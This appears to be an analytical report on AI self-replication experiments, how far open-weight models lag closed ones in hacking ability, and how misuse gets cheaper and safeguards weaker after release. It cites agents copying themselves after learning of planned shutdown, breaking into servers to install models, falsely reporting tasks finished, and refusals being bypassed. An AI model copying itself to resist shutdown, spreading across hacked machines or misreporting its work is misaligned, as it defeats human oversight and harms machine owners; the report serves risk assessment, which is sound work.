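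The same person said that researchers had introduced replication mainly as a benchmark. It was concrete, fairly easy to measure and roughly correlated with other dangers, but people had begun to treat it as a threat in its own right. Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have moved towards a view like this person's, since both have removed replication from the capabilities that trigger their main safeguards.

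Replication remains a useful benchmark because it requires an agent to complete a long task with several different parts. But the debate has not shown that an agent that is hard to eliminate could also cause a catastrophe. The tests below all concern how hard an agent would be to eliminate.

### Tests that gave agents access to the destination

The earliest claims of success came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested agents running on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They told each agent to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, then did not intervene. A run counted as a success if it produced a separate, working copy with the same functions as the original.

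The Llama agent succeeded in five of ten runs and the Qwen agent in nine. Neither refused in any run. In three failed runs, the Llama agent misinterpreted what copying itself involved, in some cases starting a dummy program instead of a model. In another failed run, an agent shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict between programs, which ended the run.

The main experiments ran on a single isolated computer powerful enough for both the original and the copy. These agents did not have to obtain a machine, pay for anything or get past any security. The test therefore shows that the models could install and start complex software, in this case a copy of themselves.

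A second study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested many more models and added a separate virtual machine as the destination for the copy. The 32 AI systems had ten tries each. The agent had to log in to a simulated cloud service with credentials the researchers supplied, transfer its files to the new machine, and start both the model and the agent software there. The researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list, so the agent had to work out what was missing. The time limit was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

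Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The two best, one with 123 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, succeeded in 70% of their runs. A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

More capable models generally succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.69 between a model's success rate and its score on LiveBench, a general test of ability. No model with an average score below 39 succeeded, which Pan and colleagues interpret as a capability threshold. But ten runs per model are too few to distinguish inability from a low success rate. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten, so success rates could instead rise gradually with capability.

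Google DeepMind and OpenAI had tested their own models on similar skills and reported that the models could do only a few of the key subtasks. Pan and colleagues argue that those tests failed to draw out the models' full ability. This may be part of the explanation, since weaker models succeeded in the Fudan harness. But the tasks also differed, because the companies' tests included steps such as obtaining a machine from a real cloud provider, whereas the Fudan agents received a working login.

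### RepliBench and the component skills

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tests a much wider range of skills than the Fudan studies, but does not require an agent to combine them all in one run. AISI worked backwards from successful real-world replication to identify four things an agent would have to do: obtain a model's weights, obtain money or computing power, set up copies on new machines, and keep them running without coming back under human control. It divided these into 20 families of tasks. AISI's summary gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in the text but 86 in one figure.

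The component tests were meant to support an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it lacks a skill that the harm requires. If a model cannot do all the component tasks, it probably cannot replicate on its own. AISI does not claim that a model that passes every test can replicate, because it might still fail to join the steps together.

AISI tested seven frontier models. The best, which Palisade identifies as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine families for the hardest versions of the tasks, when it had ten tries at each task. A score based on ten tries is generous, since a model with a 7% chance on each try has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

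The models were good at tasks with clear interfaces, such as choosing and renting a suitable machine on a simulated cloud provider's website. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed completely at the identity checks that financial companies use, and they struggled to steal weights protected by realistic security or to set up copies that keep running reliably.

Models may have been able to do some of the tasks they failed. They sometimes reported a task as finished without doing anything, skipped parts that seemed ethically dubious, or identified the environment as a simulation and refused to continue. AISI expected the identity check to become easier for models to pass as image generation improved. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed identity checks for cloud computing among the steps that models could not complete reliably.

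On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The models were still better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines.

An agent with a 60% chance of completing each component task would complete four in a row only about 13% of the time, so a 60% average on these tasks would not mean a 60% chance of replicating. AISI also warns that its tasks are simplified versions of the real ones, and it judged in the same report that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

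The Fudan study and RepliBench mostly measured different things. Pan and colleagues at Fudan showed that fairly weak models could copy themselves when they had a machine to copy to. In RepliBench, AISI found that stronger models had trouble with some of the steps needed to get such a machine and keep it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on replication "speculative", partly because the two sets of results seem to conflict.

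Time horizons give a rough idea of how far models have come since then. In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* cited a METR estimate that replication would require the ability to do tasks lasting weeks. At the time, GPT-5 could manage tasks lasting a few hours. The best models can now manage about a working week, so most of that gap has closed for technical work with easily checked results, but not necessarily for staying hidden, which is a different kind of work.

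### The Palisade test

In May 2026, Palisade published a test that combined hacking and copying in a single run. An agent had to find a weakness in a server, break in, install a language model and an agent harness on it, and get that model to answer requests. Palisade deliberately chose easy targets that lacked the defences a real company would have. The table shows how often each model produced a working copy on the first target.

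| Model | Compliant runs | Working copies | Share of compliant runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 of 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 43 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 of 40 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 47 of 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 of 127 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 of 82 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 of 124 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
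| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 of 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 of 59 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Palisade's headline success rates leave out the runs in which a model refused. This makes the largest difference for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused in 77 of its 124 runs. It succeeded in nine, which is 19% of the 47 runs in which it complied but 7% of all its runs.

The rate for compliant runs is a better guide for open-weight models, since users can retrain them to stop refusing. Users of a closed model have to deal with its refusals, which reduce GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%.

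The Qwen models in the table copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, because their own weights were on their developers' servers. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore the rate at which it set up a weaker model on a machine it had broken into. Qwen would have to do any further copying, and it succeeded much less often.

On these easy targets, the success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, released nine months later, and the whole gain came from copying and starting the model. Opus 4 broke into the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's files in only eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 broke in 35 times and got a working copy 29 times. Copying and starting a model is ordinary technical work with clear error messages, which is also where METR found agents strongest.

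The open-weight models often failed to break in, and when they did break in, they often failed to copy themselves. Qwen3.5-122B broke in on 30 of its 47 compliant runs and produced a copy on nine. The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-27B broke in on 28 of 48 and produced a copy on 16. An older model of similar size, Qwen3.5-35B, broke in on nine of 25 and never produced a copy. Palisade says that late failures often came from running out of memory for text or from slow file transfers, and that it did not tune its software for any particular open-weight model.

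Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33% of runs, but this is weak evidence that they are equally capable. With 48 and 36 runs, either model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The closed and open-weight models also ran in different harnesses.

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of three hacked machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, with each copy attacking the next target.

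Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas Palisade cites a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. By the earlier arithmetic, copies that reproduce every hour and survive for ten days would spread extremely fast. But the agents in the test already had a target machine. Palisade thinks finding machines with suitable chips and exploitable weaknesses is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, so real copies would take much longer to reproduce.

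Clark describes another end-to-end test with similar stages in his newsletter. The agent found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited them 53% of the time and then replicated 88% of the time, using some ready-made tools for replication. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37%. Raising the exploitation rate to 80% would increase the overall rate to 56%, while perfect replication would increase it only to 42%. Exploitation was the weakest stage here, but not for Claude in the Palisade test, so which skill limits an agent depends on the difficulty of the targets and the help it receives.

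### Copying onto cheap devices

The Palisade test needed targets with data-centre chips, and few servers on the internet have them. In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on cheaper and more common hardware, such as television boxes and smart appliances. *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests with some security steps removed. Models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence.

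*Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 华尔街见闻, describes a test in which GLM-5.2 was installing a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model on an isolated network of eight machines. It reached all eight machines in four of five runs and seven in the other. In a separate test of installation alone, a 9-billion-parameter model got another small model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

*Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) cites critics who object that the experiments do not show self-replication because they were simplified and the controlling model ran elsewhere. The second objection also applies to the closed models in the Palisade test. If the controlling model is not copied, each new copy has only the abilities of the smaller model, and Anthropic's results suggest that models of that size cannot yet continue the process reliably.

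The Express Tribune reports that Anthropic estimates small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that replicators carrying their own small models would follow soon afterwards. Anthropic extrapolated this estimate from simplified tests.

In the experiments, fifteen television boxes costing $55 each together ran a model with 26 billion parameters, but at only 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 400-token reply, or roughly 300 words, takes about 17 minutes. The researchers estimated that two million such devices, the size of one well-known criminal network at its peak, would provide about as much computing power as 40 high-end data-centre chips.

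This supports the objection that rogue agents would have far less computing power than leading companies, which use such chips by the hundred thousand. It also supports the claim that they would be hard to eliminate, since the owners of two million neglected devices are unlikely to clean them all up. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic警告* (2026), Anthropic expects copies to spread slowly, taking days to double in number, and said it had not yet found any replicator running out of control.

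### Whether agents try to copy themselves

In nearly all of these tests, a person told the agent to replicate, so the results measure capability rather than propensity.

There is some evidence that agents tend to copy themselves without being told to under particular conditions. Pan and colleagues report runs in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without an explicit instruction. These successful cases show that this can happen, but not how often. In their 2024 study, an agent also copied itself just before a shutdown, but the researchers had added code that instructed it to.

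An agent might also copy itself as a way of doing its job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sets up a scenario in which agents have to keep an AI service running while an automated process repeatedly shuts parts of it down. Palisade reports that Zhang and colleagues tested models under this kind of operational pressure in 2025, and that more than half of the models tried to replicate. Making more copies is an obvious way to keep a service available, so an agent may do it without trying to escape. The danger is that it ignores limits on how many copies it may make or where it may make them.

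AISI, by contrast, saw no spontaneous attempts to replicate in its evaluations, even as the models became much more capable of it. Palisade concludes that current systems may not have a lasting motive to copy themselves. It expects training on longer tasks to make such motives more likely, because an agent that stays running has a better chance of finishing its work.

A criminal can instruct an agent to copy itself, so the agent needs no motive of its own. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals doing this than about an AI system suddenly spreading on its own.

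## How soon open-weight models match closed ones

Someone who wants to run a harmful agent needs a model that will do the work and that no company can switch off. Open-weight models suit this purpose, but the most capable models are closed. The capability lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most measurements of this lag from 2026 fall between two and seven months.

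### How researchers measure the lag

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given test score to when an open-weight model does. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag using a general index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Its weights became public on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 reached that score.

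On 3 December, 337 was still the best open-weight score, and Fable 5.1 had reached it 93 days earlier. This lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. If a new leader appeared every 60 days, always 64 days behind at release, the lag would vary between 64 and 124 days and average 94. Lags measured on release days are therefore lower than the average lag over time.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them on its general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better.

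The word "significantly" makes a large difference to the estimated lag because every score on the index is uncertain. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open-weight model had to have the higher score outright, the lag would be six months instead of four.

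### Levels that open-weight models have not reached

Researchers can measure the full lag only after an open-weight model has caught up. Until then, they know only that it is at least as long as the time that has passed.

Leaving out capability levels that open-weight models have not yet matched can make the typical lag look too short. Suppose open-weight developers need three months to match half of all new levels and twelve months to match the other half. Six months after a burst of closed releases, every completed lag would be three months long. The twelve-month lags would not appear in the data for another six months.

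AISI's first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), matches the best open-weight models to closed models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing, and no open-weight model had matched them by July. AISI warned that its result was "not predictive" of whether future open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

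### What the measurements show

Epoch AI, Raschka, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have all compared open-weight models with closed ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The most recent result is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from December.

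| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | Best at each date | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Raschka | General index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
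| AISI | 32-step cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Newer cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2 most similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, in general ability and to Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in hacking. The lags for these comparisons and the lag in the last row are the differences between the models' release dates.

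AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months in hacking. For 2026 models, the lag was 4 to 7 months. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI's measure of the general lag grew from three months to four. The two trends do not contradict each other, since hacking is only one skill and started from a longer lag, but they do not support the claim that open-weight models are catching up everywhere.

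### Public and private tests

Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. When a benchmark's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, or a developer can tune its model for that kind of question. The model's score then exaggerates its ability. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. This would make its four-month estimate too short.

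CAISI's results for software engineering fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a private benchmark in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. GLM-5.2 also trailed Claude Opus 4.8 by more on PortBench (19 points) than on SWE-Bench Verified (12 points). Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

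PortBench may also require skills that GLM-5.2 lacks for other reasons, so two benchmarks cannot show how much of the difference is due to leaked questions. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found a similar pattern, with lags of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private results may overstate the lag, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

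CAISI's estimate of the lag in hacking may be too low for the same reason. It relies mainly on two public benchmarks, whereas the estimate for general ability includes PortBench. That could be part of why GLM-5.2 was four months behind in hacking but six months overall.

The lag also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, which is longer than either of the general averages it reports.

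### The 32-step cyber range

Short tests can miss weaknesses that matter in an agent. Each of AISI's short hacking tasks tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" requires 32 steps in sequence across a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

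GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the range, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did worse. It matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months old and had not been at the frontier in hacking even when it was new.

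A longer lag on long tasks would be expected if errors multiply across steps. But AISI could not tell whether the open-weight models stalled because they lost track of a long task or because one step was too hard. AISI also has far fewer ranges than short tasks, and treats the comparison on ranges as weaker evidence.

The security company Irregular found much the same thing. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 overall but reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the challenges in a set of multi-stage attack scenarios. It often completed an early stage but could not build on that progress to complete the rest.

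Open-weight models soon got further. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

Whether Kimi K3 matched the closed models therefore depends on how often an attacker needs the model to succeed. If the attacker can retry freely, one success in ten might be enough, and by that standard open-weight models caught up on this range in July. An attacker with only one attempt would have had to wait for a better model.

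The same assessment tests whether models can turn known flaws in a web browser's software into working attacks. Models earn partial credit for intermediate stages, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But on none of the 41 flaws did Kimi K3 reach the last and most severe stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it on 20 flaws on average. For attacks that need this stage, a lag estimated from the overall scores would be misleading.

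None of these results shows that an open-weight agent could break into a well-defended company. The range has no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately built in a path to the goal.

### Which models and dates to compare

Raschka puts Kimi K3.1 Pro two months behind the frontier, and AISI's comparison puts it about five months behind. Both estimates can be right because Raschka used a general index, while AISI tested long attacks on simulated networks, where open-weight models have tended to lag further.

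The measured lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June 2026 but was not Anthropic's most capable model by December. Measuring from when a company first trains a model, rather than when it announces or releases it, would make every lag longer.

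For someone who wants a model that nobody can switch off, the lag between closed and open-weight models ends when the weights are published, which can be later than the model's first release. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service in October and published the weights in November. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3.

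Test conditions can push the result in either direction. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. UK AISI and CAISI switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary users of the closed models face, so their comparison measures what the models can do, which is more than the public could get from the closed ones.

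### What a lag in months means for ability

The faster the frontier moves, the larger the capability gap that a six-month lag produces. If time horizons double every four months, they double one and a half times in six months, so an open-weight model with a six-month lag has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. If the best closed model can do 40-hour tasks half the time, the best open-weight model can do 14-hour tasks half the time.

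The ratio between the two horizons stays constant as long as the lag and the doubling time do. Four months later, the horizons are 80 hours for the closed model and 28 for the open-weight one, and four months after that they are 160 and 57. The gap in hours widens, but the open-weight horizon also keeps growing. If some kind of attack becomes feasible at a horizon of 100 hours, the closed model reaches that horizon after 5.3 months and the open-weight model after 11.3. The lag therefore delays the danger by six months but does not prevent it.

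If progress speeds up, open-weight models could fall further behind closed ones in ability while still reaching any given level six months late. When horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, a six-month lag means that closed models' horizons are 1.8 times as long as those of open-weight models. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they are 3.2 times as long.

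Measured ratios have been somewhat smaller than the one in the example. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted METR's data and found that open-weight models lagged by about 4.4 months and that closed models' time horizons doubled every 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. agentlab-fun reports that GLM-5, which Z.ai released in February 2026, was 5.7 months behind on the hacking horizons from the Lyptus study. Those horizons were doubling every 5.7 months, so GLM-5's horizon was about half as long as the frontier's.

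A model whose time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2.8 can still complete some of the same tasks. On METR's curve, with a β of 1, a model with a 14-hour horizon completes about 26% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 50% for the closed model. An attacker who can easily retry therefore does not have to wait for open-weight models to catch up fully.

### Reasons the lag might shrink

Open-weight developers can copy what leading companies do. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. They can also read published research and study a finished product to work out roughly how it was built. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a leading company makes a discovery and jumps ahead, then others identify what it did and close the gap.

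They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that open-weight models took half as long to match the first closed model of each era as they had in the era before. Three eras are very few data points, and they acknowledge that choosing the best model at a given time is subjective. They also compare open-weight models only with the first closed model of each era, and the best closed models may be much more capable by the time an open-weight model matches it.

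GLM-5.3 shows how quickly a developer can improve a model it already has. Z.ai announced it in August, two months after GLM-5.2, and built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model. According to the company, all the gains came from further training of that base. If that is right, open-weight developers can make substantial progress without the expense of training a new base model.

Forecasts that the lag will soon vanish have a poor record, though. In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line from one general index and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not mean this seriously, and when he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka found a lag of 93 days on a related index. Mozilla estimates that open-weight horizons double every 3.9 months, against 5.5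 for closed ones. At those rates, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months, but the nearly flat average across Dborin's 18 benchmarks is a reason to doubt that.

### Reasons the lag might grow

Most leading open-weight models come from China, which has much less computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If new abilities come to depend on ever larger training runs, Chinese developers will find it harder to keep up.

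Nearby computing power does not guarantee a strong open-weight model. Amazon Ergo, the best US open-weight model, was 175 days behind closed models when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, almost three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro had been. A company with plenty of chips may prefer to use them for models it keeps closed.

Distillation may also copy some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at building attacks. Closed models often refuse such work, which would leave a developer who distills from them with few good examples to train on. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's stronger results a few months later show that the weakness did not last.

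Developers of closed models can also withhold their best systems, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Competitors cannot distil a model they cannot access. Withholding can also make the published lag too short, because Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results. Suppose a company uses a model privately for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it four months after the release. The published lag would be four months, even though the ability had existed for ten months.

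### How long the jump of April 2026 took to match

Within months of AISI's warning, evidence emerged about the jump that its July estimate could not cover. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in late September that openly available models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, five months after Mythos Preview was announced. They also found that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete attacks on software without human help.

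Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and "strong" is a looser standard than an equal score. Epoch AI's hacking index gives a less dramatic result, placing GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Since GLM-5.3 was released in August, that puts it level with the frontier of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

The Kimi K3.1 Pro result is better evidence that an open-weight model has caught up with the April jump. AISI found it comparable to Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. With so few attempts, the models' true success rates could still differ substantially.

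If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which preceded it by two months, open-weight models matched the April jump by November, at most seven months later. Seven months is at the upper end of the lags AISI had measured for smaller advances, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Neither model completed the hardest of the new ranges, so the lag at that level can't be measured yet.

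## How a capability gets easier to use after release

An open-weight model becomes easier to misuse after release, even though the published weights stay the same. The price of a given level of performance falls, users remove the safeguards its developer trained into it, and people learn to get better results from it.

### The falling price of performance

Price limits how long an attacker can run an agent and how many attempts they can afford. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. They tracked the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks over time. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna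 scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

Suppose the AI work for an attack costs $10,000 today. If its price fell at the average rate, the same work would cost about $770 after one year and $59 after two.

Costs fall fastest for the newest capabilities, which worry defenders most. The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition brings the price down. If the rate slowed smoothly between those two figures, a $10,000 run at the frontier would cost about $270 after one year and $28 after two. A $10,000 run at a level that models first reached two years ago would still cost about $2,100 a year from now.

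These figures follow the cheapest model at each date, so an attacker gets the full saving only by switching to newer models. They also may not apply to harmful agents, because the benchmarks in Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) cover mathematics, science and games, and include no long tasks like breaking into a network. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year on a set of tests that includes software engineering, which is closer to what a hacking agent does. At five-fold a year, the $10,000 run would still cost $400 after two years.

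Readers of Roodman and Bye's article raised two further objections. The first was that the price of finished work also includes retries, checking and a person's time, which probably get cheaper much more slowly. The second was that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price. The second objection is weaker for open-weight models, because anyone can run them for the cost of the computing power.

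### What a simulated attack costs

AISI published the cost of runs on its 32-step cyber range, based on the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | Further than GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | About as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | Stalled after step 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | Less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

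A human expert would need 20 hours for this range, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour. Even the most expensive run in the table costs little by comparison, so the price of the model was already a minor obstacle to a single attack of this size. Lower prices matter more to an attacker with hundreds of targets.

An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run. But if V4-Pro lacks a skill the next step requires, all 71 runs will stop at about the same place. The saving is more useful on tasks the cheaper model can do. On short hacking tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. In the same comparison for another pair of models, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17.

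Harder tasks cost more. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each.

### Models that run on a home computer

An attacker who runs a model at home doesn't need an account with a hosting company, which might keep records or cut off the service. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For instance, on the science test that Roodman and Bye used, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74% in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, had scored in December 2024.

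Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. A model that answers exam questions well may still be a poor agent. Long tasks need a lot of memory, and running out of it was a common reason for late failures in Palisade's replication test.

Small models can already do some short harmful tasks. In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen and tapping. They based the tasks on real violations of laws and regulations, including online fraud, harassment and fake reviews. Five agents each attempted 50 tasks on a real phone, with a limit of 30 steps, and completed 68.8% on average.

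The models run on a company's servers cost between 1.4 and 21.5 cents a task. Sun and colleagues treat the cost of the small local models as negligible, since two of them fit on one consumer graphics card. One of those two, with 8 billion parameters, completed 78% of the tasks on the phone and averaged 58 seconds a task, compared with 78 seconds for a person. If a $2,500 card ran such tasks continuously for a year, the hardware would cost about half a cent per task, plus electricity.

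These completion rates don't show that the agents could work unattended. A person approved every action, and the researchers blocked the final harmful step, such as sending a message. They counted a mass posting or reporting task as complete after two posts or reports.

### Safeguards that a developer loses

The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, block dangerous requests with separate filters, ban users, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. It was downloaded over three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot recall those copies.

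A developer can publish a filter alongside a model's weights, but anyone running the model can switch the filter off. A hosting company can still monitor its own customers, but not people who run the model on their own machines.

Refusal training changes a model's weights, so the model still refuses some requests after someone downloads it. CAISI tested this in GLM-5.2 with 30 hacking requests that had an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI then gave it in which an agent had to develop a working attack on a piece of software.

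The second set of tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do the same kind of work for good reasons. A model that refused all such work would be much less useful to defenders, but one that accepts it will also help attackers who don't reveal their purpose.

Models also seem less likely to refuse harmful tasks when acting as agents than in conversation. Sun and colleagues asked the 8-billion-parameter phone model to judge whether tasks were harmful. It identified 69% of the harmful ones, but refused none when told to carry out the same tasks. The researchers suggest that training the model to operate a phone may have weakened its earlier safety training, or that safety training based on conversations does not fully carry over to agents.

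Closed models had this problem too, but to very different degrees. GPT-5.4 refused 76% of the tasks on the phone, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 14% and completed the rest.

### Refusals do not survive tampering

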